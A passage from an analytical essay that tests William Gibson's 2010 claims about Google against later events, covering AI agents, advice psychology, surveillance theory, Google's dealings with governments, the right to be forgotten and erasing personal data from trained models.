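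Farrell and colleagues could give a better reply than Chiang. Markets also produce knowledge that nobody had beforehand, since no trader alone could have worked out the right price of wheat, so novelty doesn't prove that a system is an agent. But a market finds prices only while people keep buying and selling, whereas a model can work on a proof overnight without anyone contributing anything. The comparison with social institutions seems to me to fail here, although it remains a good guide to where the models came from and who profits from them.

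Long tasks also make AI look more like a genie. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, translated about 535,000 lines of Sumner's software from one programming language to another in eleven days, with one engineer supervising. Human programmers had written the original, so Claude was also building on people's work, as in Gibson's reef. But the translation took thousands of steps towards a goal, which is the kind of work HAL does in *2001* and a search engine does not.

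Gibson's doubt that anything would ever become AI as people had imagined it has not held up. He had in mind a really smart computer that could argue with you that it was sentient, and current models can make that argument. His description did not require the argument to be true, and whether it would be is a separate question. His thirty years run until 2040, but anyone who laughs then at people for having expected intelligent computers will have to explain what these machines are. Leinster anticipated current AI better than either Gibson or the makers of *2001*. His fictional home appliance answers ordinary questions from a store of human records, combines those records into facts that no one had discovered, and becomes dangerous when its safeguards fail.

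### Dinner, a film and the personal agent

Gibson gave no evidence for his idea that someone who asked about dinner would accept a film suggestion from a genie but resent one from Google. Research on the psychology of advice supports only part of it.

In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) found that when unsolicited advice went against what people already preferred, they tended to do the opposite. This suggests that the dinner-seeker would resent the advice, but it gives no reason to think they would resent it less from a genie, because what annoys people is being contradicted.

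People also don't generally distrust advice because it comes from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to make estimates and let them revise their answers after seeing advice. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Taste may be different, since Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found that people favoured AI recommendations when they cared about practical qualities and human ones when they cared about pleasure. A film is mostly a matter of pleasure, so this finding counts against both Google and the genie.

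None of these experiments tests what Gibson thought mattered, which was whose machine it is. To test that, a researcher would have to give people the same unexpected suggestion from the same assistant, and tell half that the assistant worked only for them and the other half that it belonged to an advertising company.

Google has, in a sense, been recommending films for years through YouTube, which it owns. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching. These viewers were already looking for something to watch, not somewhere to have dinner, so the suggestions didn't interrupt them. Still, people will evidently let Google choose their entertainment for hours at a stretch, which nobody would expect from Gibson's example.

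Personal agents now combine the private genie and the large corporation in one product. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a request, using whatever accounts the user has connected. On 2 December 2026 they became available to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta, which like Google makes most of its money from advertising, has a rival called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

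That is roughly one person in forty across the two countries, which is fast adoption for a new product but still a small minority. It shows that millions of people will accept a genie from an advertising company, which Gibson's thought experiment gave little reason to expect. But opening an account doesn't show that someone would go to the film. A better test would be how often people accept proposals they did not ask for, and whether they accept fewer once they learn that somebody paid the company to make them.

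## Watching without a watchtower, and the loss of a private past

A personal agent is useful only if it has a good deal of information about its owner's life away from the screen. The milk reminder in Eric Schmidt's interview would likewise have required Google to know which street a person was on. Gibson calls the change that put the network into the street "eversion", which is also a medical term for turning part of the body, such as an eyelid, inside out.

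### Eversion and the digital humanities

Jones (2014), in *The Emergence of the Digital Humanities*, found an early use of "evert" in Gibson's 1992 poem "Agrippa", where a storm turns an umbrella inside out. Gibson applied the word to cyberspace in *Spook Country*. Artists in that novel use GPS to attach three-dimensional images to real places, so that someone with the right headset can stand on a Los Angeles pavement and see the actor River Phoenix lying where he collapsed. The architect Marcos Novak had already used "eversion" in 1999 for "a casting outward of the virtual" into everyday space. Gibson explained the idea most plainly in a 2009 interview that Jones quotes, saying that being connected had become "our Here" and the place where a phone won't work had become "our There".

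Jones built a theory about universities on this metaphor. The digital humanities use computers to study literature, history and art, and also apply the methods of those subjects to computing. Scholars had for decades called such work "humanities computing". Jones argues that the field got its new name and wide attention between about 2004 and 2008 as part of the same cultural shift that Gibson had noticed. While the network seemed a separate world, a scholar's main task was to move old books into it. Once the network had spread into the physical world, scholars also began to bring digital material out into that world, for example by laying historical records over maps of real streets or by printing solid objects from digital files.

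Jones's evidence is mostly coinciding dates. He notes that Google opened its maps to outside programmers in 2005, the year scholars founded an international alliance of digital humanities organisations, and that one of the field's journals first appeared in 2007, the year the iPhone came out. He calls these pairings suggestive and denies that the technology caused anything by itself. But the American government also opened an office to fund the digital humanities in 2008, and new funding is usually enough to explain why academics adopt a new name.

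Lennon complained instead that Jones had discussed Gibson's metaphor at length but left out the gloom of "Google's Earth", along with the wars and financial crisis of the decade Jones was describing. Lennon is right about the gloom. The first chapter of Jones's book opens with a passage from the essay but cuts it off at the words "Colonized the physical", just before the essay becomes political. In the next sentence, Gibson calls Google a structural unit of the world, and he then discusses empires, the Panopticon and citizens without rights.

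Jones says that people give the network their data daily, "whether fully aware or fully consenting or not", and in his later chapter he mentions risks to privacy and civil liberties. That is perhaps enough for a book about humanities departments. But without the politics, eversion is little more than the observation that people now carry the internet around with them, whereas Gibson was also asking who can see them while they do.

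### Why Gibson rejects the Panopticon

Jeremy Bentham worked out the final design of his prison in 1791 with his brother Samuel and the architect Willey Reveley. As *Jeremy Bentham watches the chickens* describes it, the building was a large six-storey cylinder of cells, with the guards in a lodge at the centre. Bars across the front of each cell let the guards see in at any time. The guards couldn't look at everyone at once, but the prisoners could never tell when someone was looking, so they would have to behave as if someone always was.

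Michel Foucault turned this building into a theory of modern power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that people who may be under observation begin to police themselves. Peacock, Bruun and colleagues explain in *Surveillance* (2023) that his reading shaped research on electronic monitoring in the 1980s and 1990s, before later writers turned to mobile forms of watching that ran in several directions.

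Gibson thinks Bentham's Panopticon is a poor comparison for Google because Bentham's eye "looks down from a central viewpoint, the gaze of a Victorian warder". Google has no such warder, since the people it watches also do the watching.

Gibson doesn't mention another difference that seems at least as important. The Panopticon works only if the prisoners know about the lodge, whereas Google learns most about people who have forgotten that it is recording them. When Americans found out about large-scale watching, some began to act a little like Bentham's prisoners. *Surveillance Culture* (Lyon, 2017) reports a Pew survey taken after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. About a quarter of those who knew of the agency's programmes had changed how they used phones, email or search engines, but most had carried on as before.

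Haggerty and Ericson dropped the watchtower a decade before Gibson. In *The surveillant assemblage* (2000), they argued that both Orwell's Big Brother and Foucault's Panopticon distract from how separate systems were joining up. A bank, a shop, an employer and a police force each record part of a person's life for their own reasons. Anyone who combines the records gets a "data double", a profile that can be studied and targeted in the person's absence. Eneman, Ljungberg and colleagues, in *The Ontological Shift in Surveillance* (2025), still call the theory "profoundly influential" after twenty-five years. It fits the early web better than it fits Google, because surveillance has a centre again when one company holds most of the records. In 2012 Google gave itself permission to combine what it knew from search, Gmail, YouTube and its other services.

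The futurist Jamais Cascio came closer to Gibson's idea. In *BANI and the Participatory Panopticon*, Cascio (2023) recalls that he began writing about the "participatory panopticon" in 2003 and speaking about it publicly in 2005, when phone cameras still took terrible pictures. He expected people to record one another constantly. Treder (2009), in *Participatory Panopticon's Bumpy Road*, stresses that neither one governmental Big Brother nor "a handful of corporate siblings" would do this recording, though both might also exist. According to P2P Foundation's *James Cascio on the Participatory Panopticon*, the powerful would also find it harder to lie, cheat and steal. Bystanders' videos of police violence have since partly confirmed this, although Cascio adds that officers can switch off their own body cameras.

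Anders Albrechtslund, writing about social networks in 2008, was even more positive. He called such surveillance "potentially empowering, subjectivity building and even playful", a phrase that Lyon quotes. Friends often follow one another's lives online because both sides enjoy it. Lyon agrees that fun is one reason people put up with surveillance, and gives familiarity and fear as the others.

### Who sees the picture

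In Cascio's and Albrechtslund's accounts, the people who take part can see each other. Gibson's users are "individual retinal cells", which can't see anything themselves. They respond to light and pass on signals, and the picture forms somewhere else. The comparison suits Google fairly well, because people supply the signals and the company gets the resulting picture, but this undermines Gibson's larger claim that Google is an eye "for the entire human species".

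Andrejevic (2011), in *Surveillance and Alienation in the Online Economy*, makes this objection using Robert Gehl's division of websites into two layers. Users post, search and make friends much as they like on the surface, while underneath the company records all of it and decides what to do with the records. Zuboff, in *Caveat Usor*, calls the result "epistemic inequality", meaning a growing gap between what people can know and what others can know about them.

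Google does share some of what it collects. Anyone can look up a stranger or examine a street in another country, and since 2009 users have been able to see much of the data in their own accounts. But they can't see what Google has worked out by comparing them with everyone else. Bentham's prison design was more open in this respect, because he wanted the public to be free to enter the central lodge, where they could watch the prisoners and check on the guards. Gibson is right that Google has no warder at a window, but it still has a central view of its users that the public can't inspect.

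Andrew Leonard had himself referred to the Panopticon a week earlier, in a column about a woman filmed putting a cat in a bin. He thought the loss of privacy was unavoidable, and in Salon he called Google's helpfulness and its excessive knowledge of people "complementary". This is true of Priority Inbox, which can't work without learning whose messages a person reads.

It doesn't follow that the company may use what it learns for anything else. Andrejevic imagines a community that wants a new road and hears that a private firm will build one if it can track every traveller and use the records to manipulate them. The community would probably ask whether it could have the road without the tracking. Gmail later showed that Leonard's bargain combined two separate bargains, only one of which was necessary. In 2017 Google said it would stop scanning the contents of personal Gmail accounts to choose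 advertisements, and it went on sorting mail and blocking spam.

### Citizens without rights

Gibson's only evidence that Google resembles a state is that it "handily says no to China. Or yes". That was accurate in the summer of 2010. The Chinese government had objected to Google automatically redirecting mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. At the end of June, Google replaced the redirect with a link that users had to click, and in July China renewed Google's licence.

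Within a few hours of the essay's appearance in print, ennui.bz, a commenter in the MetaFilter thread, wrote that the worst idea in cyberpunk, the kind of science fiction that made Gibson famous, was that large corporations can exist outside large governments, and that Google's relationship with China proved the point. Later events support this view. China blocked almost all of Google's services in 2014. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China, called Dragonfly. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project. Google could refuse to censor, but the Chinese government could then keep it out of the country, and Google had no comparable power over China.

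Other governments have also made Google act against its wishes. In September 2021 it removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials threatened to prosecute its employees in Russia. The European Commission has fined it billions of euros for abusing its market power, and an American court has ordered it to share search data with rivals. Gibson calls Google a structural unit of the world, but governments still decide some of the names on its maps. Since February 2025, people in the United States have seen the "Gulf of America" on Google Maps, people in Mexico the Gulf of Mexico, and people elsewhere both names.

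Governments also want Google's data. Another MetaFilter commenter, bukvich, wrote in 2010 that if he were on a terrorism watch list and the authorities had access to that data, they could study nearly everything he did online. Three years later, the Snowden documents showed that they had a good deal of access. Lyon writes that the National Security Agency mined the customer databases of Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. Google denied giving the government direct access to its servers. Further documents then showed that the agency and its British counterpart were copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres, which Google later encrypted.

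Australia offers the best support for Gibson's comparison. In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country if parliament made it pay news publishers. Parliament passed an amended law the next month, and Google stayed and signed agreements with publishers. Few companies could credibly threaten a nation of 25 million people in this way. But Google was bargaining over the terms on which it would obey the law, as a mining company might.

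Gibson was right that users have no say in what Google decides. Most of its shareholders don't either, because in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin still held more than half the votes in its parent company through special shares. The phrase "without rights" is less accurate now, at least in Europe, where governments have given people the right to demand a copy of the data Google holds about them, object to some uses of it and ask for its removal.

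### Training wheels

In Gibson's mock answer to Schmidt's name-change remark, Google would issue children with "training wheels" identities, and each new adult could choose whether to keep any link with the old one. The Mary Sue's *William Gibson on Google and Childhood* quotes his suggestion that a person with no recorded childhood would look suspicious to employers, so an industry would develop to supply false adolescences and "gainfully employ a great many writers of fiction".

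The serious objection behind the joke is that Google, with "as yet unimagined tools of transparency", would eventually link the adult to the child anyway. Some evidence for this already existed, though Gibson doesn't cite it. In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Within a few days, New York Times reporters used the searches of user 4417749 to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

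Face recognition has made the problem worse, because it can match people to old photographs even after they change their names. Schmidt said in 2011 that Google had built a tool for finding people by their faces and had decided not to release it, which counts in Google's favour and against Gibson's "would". But Gibson was right about the risk, even if he perhaps named the wrong company, because other companies did release such tools. A website called PimEyes now lets anyone with a picture of a stranger look for more.

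### The right to be forgotten

Gibson used the name-change idea as an example of law arriving after technology, but some of the law already existed. A European directive of 1995, adopted three years before Google was founded, gave people a right to have certain personal data erased. On 30 July 2010, a month before the essay appeared, Spain's data protection agency used the national version of that law to order Google to remove links about Mario Costeja González. A newspaper had printed notices in 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. He had long since settled the matter, but the notices still came up in searches for his name.

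The agency took up about ninety such complaints, including his. Zuboff describes two others. One woman did not want her violent former husband to find her address. Another, in middle age, was embarrassed by an arrest from her student days, the kind of youthful misadventure that Schmidt and Gibson had in mind.

Google challenged the order, and on 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it. Under the ruling, a search engine must, on request, remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it. The page itself stays online, and people can still reach it through other searches. The same court decided in 2019 that Google does not have to remove the links worldwide.

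Schmidt told shareholders that the court had struck the wrong balance between "a right to be forgotten and a right to know". Zuboff replies that there was nothing to balance, because the right to be forgotten is itself a right to know, and the court had only moved it from Google to the individual. This is ingenious but not very convincing, because Costeja González already knew about his debts. The loss fell on people who might have wanted to check on him before doing business with him, and the court took them into account when it made an exception for the public interest.

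Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, sets out the right in more detail. It covers data that a company no longer needs or handled unlawfully, and data that an online service collected from a child. The preamble says that people can still use the right once they are adults. Exceptions include free expression, legal duties and historical archives.

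California took a different approach with a law that, since 2015, has required many websites and apps to let registered users under eighteen remove their own posts. The law doesn't cover copies made by other people or anything friends have posted, and the right is usually understood to end at eighteen. It therefore covers neither the adults Schmidt was talking about nor the material on their friends' pages.

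By 2025, people had asked Google to remove more than six million web addresses from the results for their names, and it had removed about half. Google's own reviewers decide first, though anyone they turn down can go to a national regulator or a court. Gibson's super-state looks less far-fetched here than it does in China, because Europe, in giving people a right against Google, made Google the first judge of millions of small disputes about privacy and free speech.

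The right to be forgotten supports only part of Gibson's claim. The rule came before the search engine, but a court did not settle that it applied to Google until sixteen years after those notices were printed.

### Erasure from a trained model

A search index has an entry for each page, so an engineer can remove a link without disturbing the rest. In a language model, what was learned about a person is spread over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. A company can delete the person from the training data and retrain the model, which may cost many millions of dollars. Researchers have developed cheaper "machine unlearning" methods that adjust the finished model, but users can sometimes recover the supposedly forgotten material by asking the right questions. The simplest option is to leave the model unchanged and block its answers about the person.

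The Austrian privacy group noyb tested the law in April 2024 with a complaint about ChatGPT, which kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. That December, the board of European data protection regulators advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could in some cases order a company to erase the model itself.

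American regulators had already gone that far in a case about children. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting data from children under thirteen through a diet app without their parents' proper consent. The settlement required the company to delete the data and destroy any algorithms developed from them. It is easier to demand this of a company with a diet app than of one whose model has hundreds of millions of users.

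Blocking a name is roughly what the European court required of Google in 2014, when it left the page in place and removed one route to it. That remedy worked partly because few people had the patience to look for somebody's old mistakes by other routes. But an AI agent can search under a school, a town and a nickname, then read and compare a hundred pages in a few minutes. Removing the link would not stop it from connecting an adult with a childhood they had disowned.
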